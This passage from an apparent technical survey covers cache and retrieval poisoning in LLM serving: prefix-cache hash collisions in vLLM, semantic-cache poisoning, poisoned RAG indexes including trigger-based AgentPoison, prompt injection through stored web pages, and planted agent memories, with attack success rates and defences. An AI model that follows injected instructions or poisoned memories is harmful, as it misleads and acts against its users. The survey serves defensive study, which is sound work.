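- anything else that makes the block distinct, such as a fingerprint of an image or a label for a group of users.

Each block's key includes the previous block's key, so it represents the whole prompt up to that point. If the hospital's and the insurer's prompts both begin with the vendor's instructions and then differ, their keys match only through the last full block before the difference, even if both prompts later contain the same paragraph. In one of vLLM's examples, with blocks of four tokens, a new prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one, but vLLM reuses only eight because the third block matches only in part. When memory runs short, vLLM discards the blocks that have gone unused for longest. It discards the end of a finished prompt before the beginning, because other prompts are more likely to share the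 beginning.

Some systems instead reuse a passage's cached results regardless of the text before it. *HijackKV* (2026) shows that the text one user places before a passage can then affect the results another user receives. It calls ordinary prefix caching secure because the reused results depend only on text the requester also sent. That holds only if different texts never share a cache key.

### Four rules for a safe key

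When keys collide, the model works from the results for one text although the user sent another, and nobody sees an error. The formula for a key that Wu, Ying and colleagues give in *Cache Me, Catch You* is the first of two steps in a cache lookup:

k = H(S(d, m), id)

v = F(R(k, K), V)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | The input, such as a text or an image's pixels |
| m | Information about the input, such as an image's width and height |
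| S | Serialization, which turns d and m into one string of bytes |
| id | An optional label for a user or group |
| H | The function that derives the key |
| k | The key for the new request |
| K, V | The stored keys and the stored values |
| R | The search for a stored key that matches k |
| F | The step that fetches the value stored under that key |
| v | The value that the server reuses |

They then give four rules:

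1. Serialization must be faithful. If S(d₁, m₁) = S(d₂, m₂), the two inputs must be equivalent.
2. Namespaces must be separate. If id₁ ≠ id₂, then k₁ ≠ k₂.
3. Hashing must resist collisions. For any two different strings x₁ and x₂, the chance that H(x₁) = H(x₂) must be negligible.
4. Retrieval must be safe. The server may return a value only if the match, whether exact or by similarity, satisfies the other rules.

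### Fast hash functions and the test against vLLM

Wu, Ying and colleagues surveyed the main open-source programs. The table covers those with a prefix cache and gives the developers' responses as the paper reported them in February 2026.

| Program | Hash function for text | Collisions possible | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Fixed |
| AIBrix | xxHash | Yes | Fixed |
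| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | Yes | Confirmed |
| rtp-llm | Jenkins hash | Yes | Confirmed |
| TGI | xxHash | Yes | None reported |
| TensorRT-LLM | Similar to FNV | No | None reported |
| SGLang | None; it searches a tree of stored token sequences | No | Confirmed flaws in its image cache |

All the hash functions in the table are non-cryptographic. Their designers wanted speed and an even spread of values, and did not try to stop someone from deliberately finding two inputs that hash to the same value. BIND's developers made a similar choice with their random number generator.

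In a test on their own machine, Wu, Ying and colleagues ran vLLM 0.6.4 with a small open model and targeted the instructions that xAI had published for its Grok assistant. They searched for about 30 minutes on two processor cores, at a cost of about five cents, and found different text with the same key as one block of those instructions. After the server had processed the substitute text, requests with the genuine instructions reused the substitute's results, with a cache-hit rate of 100%, and the model's replies changed accordingly. The same weaknesses also let them get unwanted material past automated content review.

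An attacker has to know the instructions and act while the genuine block is missing from the cache. Popular instructions are rarely missing, because each use keeps them there. Kaminsky got around much the same protection in DNS, which engineers had believed kept popular names safe, by querying names that no cache could hold. In model serving, the protection fails when the instructions include the date, as they do in several chat services, because at least one block is then new every day. Rate limits would also slow an attacker, and the test is weak evidence about closed services such as OpenAI's, whose hash functions are unknown.

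### A hidden seed

The attacker could run the search on their own computer because anyone could calculate vLLM's keys. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reproduces the advisory that vLLM issued on 6 February 2025. The first block has no predecessor, so vLLM used None, Python's empty value, in its place. In older versions of Python, the hash of None depended on the program's location in memory and usually changed each time the program started. Python 3.12 made the hash constant, which removed what had unintentionally served as a random seed.

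vLLM 0.7.2 restored the protection by starting each chain of keys from a value that changes every time the program runs. The advisory rated the flaw, CVE-2025-25183, at only 2.6 out of 10. It estimated that accidental collisions would occur about once in a trillion requests if the cache held 50,000 prompts with an average length of 300 tokens. With blocks of 16 tokens, such a cache holds about 940,000 keys, and each new prompt looks up about 19. A 64-bit hash has 2^64 possible values, so the expected number of requests before a collision is

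2^64 / (940,000 × 19) ≈ 10^12

This is the same reasoning as in Hubert's formula for DNS, and an attacker who doesn't know the seed has to rely on similar odds. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate that for slightly longer prompts, a successful guess would take an average of 2^40 messages, or about 1.1 trillion, and cost about $88 million. Guessing might defeat a patched DNS resolver in only a few days, but it is far less practical here because the attacker must pay the service to process every guess. A successful guess would also match any one of the stored blocks, probably not the one the attacker wanted.

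Like a random source port, the seed protects the cache only while it stays hidden. *Hashrope* (2026), a design for managing long prompts, is an extreme example. If its hash uses a secret number, collisions are very unlikely to happen by accident or through blind guessing. But anyone who sees the hash of a known two-byte string can work out the number.

Seeds also make it harder for servers to share a cache, since servers with different seeds give the same prompt different keys. AIBrix manages clusters of model servers, and a report on it, *Submit #509958* (kexinoh, 2025), proposed a single secret seed for the whole cluster. The servers can then reuse one another's results, but if the seed leaks from any server, all of them are exposed.

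### A hash that needs no secret

A cryptographic hash function makes collisions infeasible even for an attacker who knows how it works, and it has no secret seed that could leak. With SHA-256, a widely used one, finding any two colliding inputs would take about 2^128 computations, and finding an input that collides with one chosen prompt would take about 2^255. DNSSEC has the same advantage over random ports, but it needed several parties to act together, whereas the operator of a model server can change the hash function alone.

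vLLM's developers nevertheless took the change in stages. The February advisory called SHA-256 the best solution but pointed to its cost in speed and memory. A contributor then measured the delay, in *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, and found that hashing 50,000 tokens took 3.64 milliseconds instead of 0.83. That is a trivial delay for a prompt about as long as a short novel. vLLM 0.8.3 offered SHA-256 as an option, and an earlier edition of vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* advised anyone serving several tenants to turn it on. Since version 0.11 it has been the default. Operators can still choose xxHash for speed, with a warning that collisions could leak private information between tenants.

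A server can also use the hash only to find a candidate, then compare the stored text with the new text byte by byte before reuse, as *Hashrope* proposes. The comparison takes longer for longer prompts, but an attacker can't defeat it by finding a collision.

### Images that share a key

A strong hash function can't distinguish two items if it receives identical data for both. vLLM hashed images with BLAKE3, a cryptographic function, but different images could still get the same key. According to OSV's *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), vLLM hashed only the pixel data and left out the width, height and colour mode. An image 30 pixels wide and 100 high could therefore share a key with a different image 100 wide and 30 high. vLLM also left out the separate list of colours that pixel values refer to in some image formats.

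The flaw broke the first rule because S discarded part of m. Video had the same problem, but audio was not affected because vLLM reduced it to a single sequence of values, with no shape to lose. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.9.0. According to Wu, Ying and colleagues, vLLM now converts images to one standard format and includes their dimensions, and TensorRT-LLM later adopted the same method in full.

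Wu, Ying and colleagues also list text among the inputs at risk, because some tokenizers, the programs that turn text into tokens, replace every unfamiliar character with the same token. This should do no harm by itself in a prefix cache, because the model receives only the tokens and would compute the same results for any two texts with identical tokens.

Shortening the output of a sound hash function can also make a key too short. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3480* (2026) describes a flaw in LMCache, a program that lets several model servers share prefix results. LMCache reduced each image's hash to 16 bits, the length of a DNS transaction ID. That leaves 65,536 possible values. If they are evenly spread, there is an even chance that two of about 300 images share a value. The database rates the severity low, partly because an attacker needs local access. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-10813* lists version 0.5.5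 as the first fixed version.

### Keys that omit part of the request

Web caches have long had a related error, in which the key leaves out something that changes the answer. Kettle's *Practical Web Cache Poisoning* gives a harmless example. Two people request the same page, and their browsers send a language preference, Polish for the first and English for the second. The cache's key contains the site and the page but not the preference, so the second person receives the page in Polish.

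Kettle calls the preference an unkeyed input. If an attacker finds an unkeyed input that makes the site produce a harmful page, the cache may store that page and send it to everyone who asks for the normal one. The attacker doesn't need a hash collision or a forged reply, because the site itself generates the page.

A website can use the Vary header to tell caches which other parts of the request belong in the key. Kettle found that sites made little use of it, that Cloudflare ignored it, and that developers often didn't know their software responded to those parts of the request. In *Improve security and privacy by updating HTTP Cache*, Sonzogni recommends either using Vary to add the cookie to the key for personal pages or forbidding shared caches from storing them.

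The mistake recurred in 2025 in Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites. Vercel's *CVE-2025-57752* explains that its image cache left login details out of the key, so an image meant for one user could reach others. Instead of adding the details to the key, the developers stopped passing them to the program that supplied the image, so its output could no longer depend on them.

### Which model produced the results

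Model servers can make this error without an attacker. A vendor might give each customer an adapter, a small set of weights added to a shared base model. The hospital's adapter and the insurer's then produce different intermediate results from the same prompt. vLLM's own prefix cache keeps these results separate, but large services often add a second store that many machines share. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined three programs that connect vLLM to such a store. All three omitted the adapter from the key, along with the version and numerical precision of the model's weights.

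One test used two adapters trained to label film reviews in opposite ways. One of them scored 94% on 100 short reviews alone, but 64% when it received results stored under the other. In a further experiment, replacing only the first quarter of the stored results lowered accuracy from 92% to 76%. Mixing results from different versions of a model also lowered accuracy, though less in larger models. The drop was 14.3 percentage points in the smallest model and 1.4 in the largest, where it could have been due to chance.

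These figures are close to a worst case, because Song and colleagues trained the adapters and versions to disagree. When they paired a publicly released model with its instruction-tuned version, the cache reused the wrong results for 18 of 20 prompts, yet accuracy stayed at 94%. Mixing weight precisions changed the wording of most replies without a significant loss of accuracy. How often wrong reuse occurs also depends on how a service distributes its requests. It ranged from 1.5% of requests, when each machine already held what it needed, to 83.5%, when every shared opening had been stored by a machine with a different precision.

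Wu, Ying and colleagues' first rule covers the input but not the model that processes it. Song and colleagues therefore propose a broader condition. For the same tokens x and two configurations c₁ and c₂,

KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂) ⇒ Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

where KV stands for the stored results and Key for the shared key. If the configurations would produce different results, the keys must differ.

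Different configurations can have the same name. A recent version of SGLang included an adapter's name and location in the key, but when Song and colleagues replaced the weights stored there, the server kept using the old adapter's results. Their repair for SGLang adds a fingerprint of the adapter's contents, so that identical copies in different places can share results and a changed file can't reuse old ones. The repairs to vLLM and SGLang changed the time for a successful lookup by at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs.

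## Semantic caches that reuse answers to similar questions

A semantic cache is designed to let different prompts share a key, which would be a fault in a prefix cache. Without running the main model, the software must therefore determine which differences in wording matter.

### From a question to a stored answer

For a new question q, the software finds the stored question k whose embedding E(k) is most similar to E(q). If the similarity score reaches a threshold, the software returns the answer stored with k. Otherwise it calls the main model and stores the new answer with q.

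The usual score is cosine similarity:

cos(E(k), E(q)) = E(k)·E(q) / (|E(k)| |E(q)|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing two questions point in the same direction, and falls as they diverge. Wu, Wang and colleagues give an example about NDSS, a security conference. A service that has answered "Where will NDSS 2026 be held?" can reuse that answer for "Where is NDSS 2026 taking place?"

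GPTCache rescores the five nearest entries with its second model, while the services on AWS, Azure and Alibaba use only one model. Wu, Wang and colleagues give the default threshold as 0.8 for GPTCache and Azure and 0.75 for AWS, but *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.7 for GPTCache. GPTCache's own documentation describes the scale in reverse, with no hits at 0 and every search result accepted at 1, so an operator should test the setting before relying on it.

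### When one condition changes the answer

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital's assistant, "How many days of leave can I carry over to next year?" A colleague then asks the same question but adds "if I work part-time". The two questions have nearly the same embedding because they share most of their meaning, but the correct answers may differ. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of one customer asking how to pause a subscription and another asking how to cancel one.

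A higher threshold doesn't always help. If a plain rewording of the nurse's question scores 0.91 and the part-time question scores 0.94, any threshold that accepts the first also accepts the second.

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls the missing property cache-hit validity. A hit is valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, including its conditions and instructions. Similarity depends only on the two questions, so a hit can be invalid even when they are identical, for instance if the stored answer wrongly names the Matterhorn as the tallest mountain in the Alps.

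Invalid hits are common even without an attacker. On Xin and Abouelseoud's benchmarks, a loose fixed threshold gave wrong answers to 11% to 34% of all requests. A human check found errors in the benchmarks' labels that make these rates somewhat too high. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested GPTCache's matching on pairs of Quora questions. At a threshold of 0.70, about 10% of hits returned an unsuitable answer. At 0.97, one version of the matching cut this to 3%, but found only about a fifth of the valid matches.

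Xin and Abouelseoud tried a second check for borderline scores, in which a small model judges whether the stored answer fits the new question. A perfect judge would have raised the share of requests served from the cache by 20 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf model gained at most 3.1 points on one dataset and made results worse on another. After training on examples from each dataset, it beat the fixed threshold at all 18 settings they compared. But on several years of real customer-support messages, the proportion of correct matches drifted and the training made results worse.

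### Poisoning by an ordinary user

An attacker can produce invalid hits deliberately. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' study, the attacker is an ordinary user who can send questions and read the replies but can't see the cache's contents or other users' questions. They get the model to give a false or harmful answer to a question that the cache will later treat as equivalent to a popular one. The service itself then stores this question and answer in the cache.

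The researchers took questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and MS-MARCO, and image captions from Flickr30k, all public datasets. Each test consisted of 500 attempts on a cache of 1,000 other entries. On GPTCache, the attack succeeded in 88% of attempts with text and 81% with generated images. On the cloud services, the success rate was 82% for AWS, 89% for Azure and 87% for Alibaba, although the detailed AWS results average closer to 81%. The researchers ran these tests on their own installations, so no real customers received the answers.

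One poisoned cache entry can affect many wordings of a question. In one test, a model wrote 20 rewordings of each of 20 target questions. When the attacker didn't know the cache's settings, 95.7% of the rewordings also returned the poisoned answer. When the attacker knew the embedding model and fitted the entry to the exact target question, 70.0% did.

### Expiry, busy traffic and filters

Alibaba's ten-second expiry limits the damage from a single request but hardly hinders a persistent attacker, who can keep resubmitting the poisoned entry. Wu, Wang and colleagues estimated that keeping one entry in place for a day would take about 8,600 requests and cost about 90 cents.

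Busy traffic also displaces entries from a cache of fixed size. The tests simulated 500 users who together sent about two requests a second. At that rate, if every request added an entry, new entries would fill GPTCache's default 1,000 places in a little more than eight minutes, and sooner on a busier service. Other people's questions can also block the attack, because a victim receives the poisoned answer only if no other entry matches better. The attack succeeded less often when the cache held questions very similar to the target, while the number of entries made little difference. Wu, Wang and colleagues accept that poisoning may not last on a busy service, but argue that occasional hits are enough to spread misinformation or advertising.

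They also tested three kinds of existing filter. They scored each by F1, which combines precision P, the share of flagged questions that were malicious, with recall R, the share of malicious questions that the filter flagged:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Filter | Main weakness | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag questions with unusual wording | Flags many ordinary questions | 0.37 |
| Reword each question before using it | Misses many malicious questions | 0.53 |
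| Use classifiers trained to spot malicious prompts | Miss many malicious questions | 0.50 |

These filters examine each question alone, and malicious questions often look normal. Wu, Wang and colleagues' own defence instead uses a language model to measure how improbable the stored answer is as a reply to the new question. It achieved an F1 of 0.87 on a sample of 100 mostly factual questions, but they expect it to do worse on open-ended ones. If someone asks for the best virtual-reality headset, for example, an answer that promotes an obscure brand may read naturally.

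This defence did less well in later tests. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it against attacks written to read fluently and found that 41% to 72% of the poisoned entries still reached their victims. Alibaba confirmed the risk and promised a warning in its documentation. AWS and Azure were still investigating when Wu, Wang and colleagues published.

### Similar keys and resistance to collisions

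Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue in a paper first released in January 2026 that the weakness is built into similarity matching. A good cryptographic hash has an avalanche effect, which means that changing one character of the input changes about half the bits of the output. Nobody can work gradually towards a chosen hash, because a nearly correct input gives a hash no closer to it than any other input would. With embeddings, small changes in wording must produce nearby results, or the cache would miss reworded questions. The researchers therefore describe semantic keys as fuzzy hashes, which sacrifice collision resistance to get more cache hits.

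It also gives a lower limit on errors. For one stored answer, let g be the share of incoming questions that it suits and h the share that match it. Then

Pr(wrong answer | hit) ≥ 1 − g/h

If a cached answer suits 2% of questions but the cache returns it for 5%, at least 60% of those hits are wrong. This counting argument doesn't involve an attacker. It proves that a cache that matches too broadly must make mistakes, but it gives no useful bound when the cache returns the answer for no more questions than the answer suits. The evidence that attackers can exploit real caches comes from the experiments.

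In those tests, planted entries matched 83% to 87% of victims' questions on GPTCache, depending on how much the attacker tested against the live service. The rates were 78% to 81% on AWS and 87% to 88% on Azure. Another test attacked an agent whose cache stored tool calls along with their results, and the agent's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 3.2%. In a demonstration, a user asked a trading agent about market news, and the agent reused a stored order to sell 5,000 shares.

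Secrecy protects a semantic cache less than it protects a prefix cache. Entries built for one of four embedding models still matched under another 50% to 87% of the time, so hiding the model's identity is only a partial defence. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried a salt, which is secret text that the software adds to every question before computing its embedding. It lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. Salting is weaker than the hidden seed in vLLM's prefix cache, which makes every key unpredictable, because similar questions tend to stay similar after salting, as they must for the cache to work. Giving each user a separate cache would stop one user's entries from reaching another, but it would also eliminate most of the sharing.

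### Checking the answer instead of the question

An attacker chooses the question but has less control over the answer, which the model writes. Liang and colleagues designed LaCache to use this difference. When a question matches an entry, a model generates the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer, and LaCache compares them with the opening of the stored answer. In their main tests, at most 4% of poisoned entries passed, while 85% to 93% of harmless rewordings still received a cached answer.

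The method can miss a false answer that resembles the true one. It can also miss harmful material that follows a correct opening, and 17% of such attempts succeeded. Even when a small model writes the opening, the check takes about 69 milliseconds.

### What embeddings leave out

Zhang, Yao and colleagues looked for a check that uses more of the text without calling a model at each hit. They begin with a result from information theory. Let X be the text of both questions and the stored answer, Z the embeddings of the two questions, and V whether the hit is valid. I(V; X) is the amount of information that X carries about V. Whenever the text contains something relevant that the embeddings lack, so that I(V; X | Z) > 0,

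I(V; Z) = I(V; X) − I(V; X | Z) < I(V; X)

A better way of comparing the two embeddings cannot recover information they have lost. Part of the gap exists because Z does not include the cached answer. For example, no comparison of two questions about the Alps could reveal that the cached answer is the Matterhorn.

The cache still has the stored question's full text, however, and the defence makes use of it. In the attacks they studied, a poisoned question contains a rewording of the target, which produces the match, and other material that produces the false answer. Without that other material, the stored question should be closer to what the victim asked. Deletion Gain measures this:

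DG(k, q) = max over s in D(k) of cos(E(s), E(q)) − cos(E(k), E(q))

D(k) is a set of shortened versions of the stored question k. The software splits k into four equal parts and, separately, into two-word pieces. From each split, it keeps every unbroken run of parts or pieces except the whole question. Deletion Gain is the largest increase in similarity to the new question q from replacing k with one of these shortened versions. It is negative if every shortened version is less similar to q than k is.

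| Stored question | Similarity, full text | Similarity, best shortened text | Deletion Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording of a question about John Adams's wife | 0.9958 | 0.9947 | −0.0011 | Reuse |
| Harmless question that begins "Please tell me" | 0.9385 | 0.9861 | +0.0475 | Reuse, after the Answer Check |
| Poisoned entry about a date of death | 0.9741 | 0.9959 | +0.0218 | Reject |

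The polite question shows why Deletion Gain isn't enough. "Please tell me" adds nothing to the meaning, so removing it brings the text closer to the new question, just as removing an attacker's material would. The Answer Check tests whether the deleted text influenced the stored answer y. If s* is the best shortened version, the first measure is

ADL = cos(E(k), E(y)) − cos(E(s*), E(y))

which is large when the deletion makes the question less similar to the answer. The second, called Echo, counts words that appear in both the deleted text and the answer but not in the new question. The software rejects a hit if Deletion Gain exceeds its threshold and either ADL exceeds its own or Echo is at least 1. On harmless questions with added instructions, Deletion Gain alone wrongly rejected 47.7% to 94.3% of hits. Adding the Answer Check reduced this to between 5.7% and 12.9%.

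The software computes the extra embeddings when it stores an entry, so checking each later hit takes 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds and needs no model call. However, each entry takes up another 11 to 104 kilobytes.

### How much the defence blocks

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested about 2,400 poisoned entries. Some followed Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack, some followed Zhang, Liu and colleagues' attack, and the rest came from a new set of short, fluent questions designed to be harder to detect. The table gives the share of poisoned entries that each defence blocked when it was set to reject about 5% of valid hits.

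| Defence | New fluent set | Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack | Zhang, Liu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% |
| Secret salt | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues' answer test | 40.8% | 54.6% | 47.6% |
| LaCache | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Deletion Gain and Answer Check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% |

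The share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish fell from 30.0% to 0.6% on the new set, from 80.2% to 2.6% on Wu, Wang and colleagues' attack, and from 91.6% to 1.4% on Zhang, Liu and colleagues' attack. Using a model as a judge was the strongest alternative, but it took 4.4 seconds per hit, which defeats much of the purpose of a cache.

The new defence's designers made this comparison, and LaCache did far better in its own designers' tests. The 82.0% to 98.2% range comes from the embedding model on which the new defence worked best. On the other three models, it blocked 70.5% to 79.8% of the fluent set. On similar attacks built from Quora questions, it blocked 65%, compared with 51% for a higher threshold. An operator has to set the thresholds using valid hits from their own service. On three collections of real prompts, the defence rejected 5.0% to 5.9% of valid hits.

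One of the adaptive tests gave the attacker the defence's full rule, its thresholds and feedback on earlier attempts. For about two-thirds of the 200 targets, at least one of the attacker's 12 attempts matched the target and passed the defence. Most of these entries were harmless, though, because the changes that disguised them also stopped the model from giving the false answer. The attack succeeded for 2.5% of targets, compared with 26.2% without the defence. An attacker who also knew the exact wording of the victim's question succeeded for 8.7%, down from 58.7%. These results are encouraging, but the researchers observed the trade-off between disguise and effect in particular models, and a model that follows faint hints more readily could weaken it.

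### When a plain question gets a wrong answer

The defence assumes that the model answers any plain rewording of the target question correctly. If the model already gets a question wrong, anyone who asks that question can put the error in the cache, and the stored question contains no suspicious text to delete.

*Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a rebuilt version of vCache, a semantic cache that learns from past results when reuse is safe and lets the operator set a limit on errors. In these tests, the model's fresh answers were correct only 8% to 38% of the time, and 62% to 92% of the cache's hits were wrong. The limit didn't prevent this because it only capped how often the cache disagreed with the model, which was itself usually wrong. Most office questions are probably easier than those in the test, but a shared cache still repeats whatever errors the model makes.

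The defence also relies on the stored question including everything the user sent. Some services store only the last message of a conversation, although earlier messages also shaped the answer, so a check on the stored question misses anything in those earlier messages. Kettle found the same mistake in web caches with unkeyed inputs, and the remedy is again to put the whole input into the key.

### A question has no owner

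A DNS resolver matches an exact name, and that name has an owner whose servers hold the correct record. The main DNS defences depend on these facts, and most of those defences have no direct equivalent in a semantic cache.

The bailiwick rule limits each DNS server to names in its own zone. Nobody has comparable authority over a question like "How many days of leave can I carry over?", so a semantic cache accepts an answer prompted by whichever user asks first. A forged address for www.example.com affects only that name, but a semantic cache may reuse one entry for any number of rewordings of a question, which the operator can't list in advance.

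Random ports and transaction IDs help a DNS resolver reject replies from the wrong server. In semantic cache poisoning, the vendor's own model writes the reply, so checking the source doesn't expose the attack. A digital signature would fail for the same reason. If the vendor signed every answer to show that its model produced it and that nobody had changed it since, a poisoned entry would still pass. The model itself is the nearest equivalent to an authoritative server, but querying it again would lose the savings the cache was meant to provide.

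Some questions do have something like an owner. The hospital's personnel office could write the cached answers about leave, and the vendor could prevent ordinary users' questions from adding others on that subject. This would again limit who can write to the cache, but the cache would still match questions by similarity, so it could give a part-time nurse the office's correct answer for full-time staff.

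## Search indexes, stored web pages and agent memories

A semantic cache gives the user a stored answer when a question matches an entry, whereas a search index supplies matching passages that the model reads before writing its own answer. A false passage in the index therefore does harm only if the search finds it and the model follows it.

### How a search puts a document in the prompt

Suppose the hospital's assistant searches an index of hospital policies and suppliers' web pages. Software builds the index in advance. It collects the documents, splits them into passages, computes an embedding for each passage, and stores the embedding with the text. When someone asks a question Q, the software scores every passage T:

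S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the models that compute embeddings for questions and passages, and Sim is a measure such as cosine similarity. The software places the k highest-scoring passages in the model's prompt along with the question. Before this step, many services use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and keeps the best few. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

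Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for an attack on such a system. The search must return the planted text, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. For one question,

Pr(harm) = Pr(retrieved) × Pr(wrong answer | retrieved)

In a semantic cache, the second factor is 1. With retrieval, the two conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question scores very well in the search but gives the model no answer to copy.

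### Hostile text from its genuine source

DNS cache poisoning usually attributes false data to the wrong source. A forged address for www.example.com does harm because the resolver treats it as coming from example.com's servers, and the main DNS defences all check whether it did. A poisoned document, by contrast, often does come from the source listed in the index. If a stranger publishes a hostile page on their own site, the crawler fetches it correctly and records its true address. The site's owner could even sign the page, since a signature proves where a page came from without proving that its contents are true.

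A stored web page may be false. It may also contain instructions that the agent follows as though its user had given them, which is known as prompt injection. DNS has no close equivalent, because a resolver doesn't follow instructions in the records it stores.

On many sites, a page's address also doesn't identify its author. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter at least 6.5% of its articles. If an index records only "Wikipedia" as the source, nobody can tell from that record whether a careful editor or a vandal wrote the text. The com registry had the same problem in Bernstein's Hotmail case, when it published one customer's claim about another company's server.

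### Tests of poisoned indexes

Zou and colleagues added five texts per target question to a collection of 2,681,468 texts. The attacker could not read the collection or query the model. On Natural Questions, a public set of search questions, the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The size of the collection gave little protection because the planted texts only had to rank above the few others on the same subject.

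*AgentPoison* (2024) extended the method to agents that drive cars, answer questions and handle health records. Its planted entries take effect when a request contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with under 0.1% of entries poisoned. It lowered performance on ordinary tasks by less than 1%, so routine testing would probably miss it.

These early studies used simpler search systems than most companies do. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on a system that split documents into passages and reranked them. Its success rate with GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13%. To explain the drop, they measured how much of a document's similarity to the question survives in its best passage:

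SRR = max over c of s(q, c) / s(q, D)

where D is the whole document, c is one of its passages, q is the question and s is the similarity score. With passages of 128 characters, the median for PoisonedRAG's texts was 0.32, while rerankers reliably kept only passages above about 0.70.

Reranking alone also helps. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a reranker trained only on harmless documents cut PoisonedRAG's success rate with a small Llama model from 73% to 35%, and another attack's from 86% to 3%. It also made ordinary answers slightly more accurate, so operators have good reason to use one even apart from security.

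Both groups then adapted their attacks. Nie and colleagues' new version succeeded 92% of the time against the full system with GPT-4o, although they assumed the attacker had open models similar to the victim's. *Confundo* (2026) warns that operators who test their systems with the older attacks may think those systems are safer than they are.

An attack's success also depends on how the model responds. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on five models, and the number that succeeded ranged from 7 on GPT-5.3 to 14 on Llama 4. Nine succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only one led to a safety violation. Fifteen scenarios are too few to rank the models closely. The attack needed two planted documents to appear in the same search, which happened only 44% of the time in a collection of questions about computer security. Overall success in that collection was 11%.

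### Defences that compare passages

The RobustRAG defence has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so a poisoned passage can affect only the answer drawn from it. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) found that attacks on one version succeeded about 4% of the time on average. But the method needs one model run per passage instead of a single run, and it fails on questions that require facts from several documents.

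*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) points out that comparing answers from different passages depends on honest passages outnumbering poisoned ones. If the search returns five passages and an attacker wrote all five, the answers will agree and be wrong. Agreement is evidence that an answer is correct only if the passages have independent authors, and the system can't check that without recording who wrote them.

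*Cordon-MAS* (2026) converts passages into structured claims before any agent acts on them. This removes wording that could work as an instruction but does not correct false claims. Nie and colleagues tested four other defences against their adapted attack. The attack still succeeded 69% to 84% of the time with GPT-4o on Natural Questions.

A defence can lower the attack success rate without improving the answers. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, asked the same questions of clean and poisoned indexes, with and without each defence, and compared the answers. Some defences caused the attacker's answer to appear where it had not appeared without them, and the ranking of defences changed with the scoring method.

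### Agents that read a stored copy of the web

A coding agent that searches the live web may read a page that an attacker wrote a minute earlier. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, avoids this by searching an index that OpenAI maintains and receiving stored results instead of live pages, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. If the user gives Codex full access to the computer, live search becomes the default. *Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes a middle setting, added in June 2026, that searches live but opens only pages that OpenAI's servers have approved. *Running Codex safely* shows that OpenAI limits Codex to stored results in its own work.

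Stored pages stop an attacker from changing what the agent reads after the crawler's visit, and they also block one way of stealing data. A hostile instruction may tell an agent to open a web address containing private information. On the live web, that request would send the information to the attacker's server. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data, limits browsing to stored pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that no live browsing request then leaves the company's controlled network. This protection works even if the stored page contains the hostile instruction.

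The agent can still read a hostile page that the crawler has stored and follow its instructions. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that such a page could affect the behaviour or accuracy of a reply. If the site's owner removes the hostile text, the old copy may remain. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* promises no refresh time for any particular page, and results may not show when the crawler collected them. A DNS record, by contrast, carries a TTL that its owner chose. An old copy can also help if the crawler collected the page before an attacker altered it.

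Data can leave by other routes too. In Codex, neither the search setting nor Lockdown Mode changes the network access of commands the agent runs. Connected apps may carry data out of ChatGPT. Lockdown Mode also leaves memory on, so a stored page might still cause the assistant to save a note that outlasts the conversation.

### From a document to a lasting memory

If a nurse asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's brochure, hidden text in the brochure could make the assistant save a false note about the nurse's preferences. That note may affect the assistant's replies for months after the nurse closes the brochure.

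Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack in *Hidden in Memory*. The attacker controls one document and has no access to the memory or to later conversations. The attack works only if the assistant saves the planted note, retrieves it later and acts on it. The attack on a document index did not require the saving step. The researchers tested saving on 700 pairs of documents and planted notes, and the later steps on 400 of the notes. The table shows the results for notes meant to change an agent's actions, when the model itself decided what to save.

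| Model | Saved the note | Retrieved it for a related request | Acted on it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 95% | 82% |
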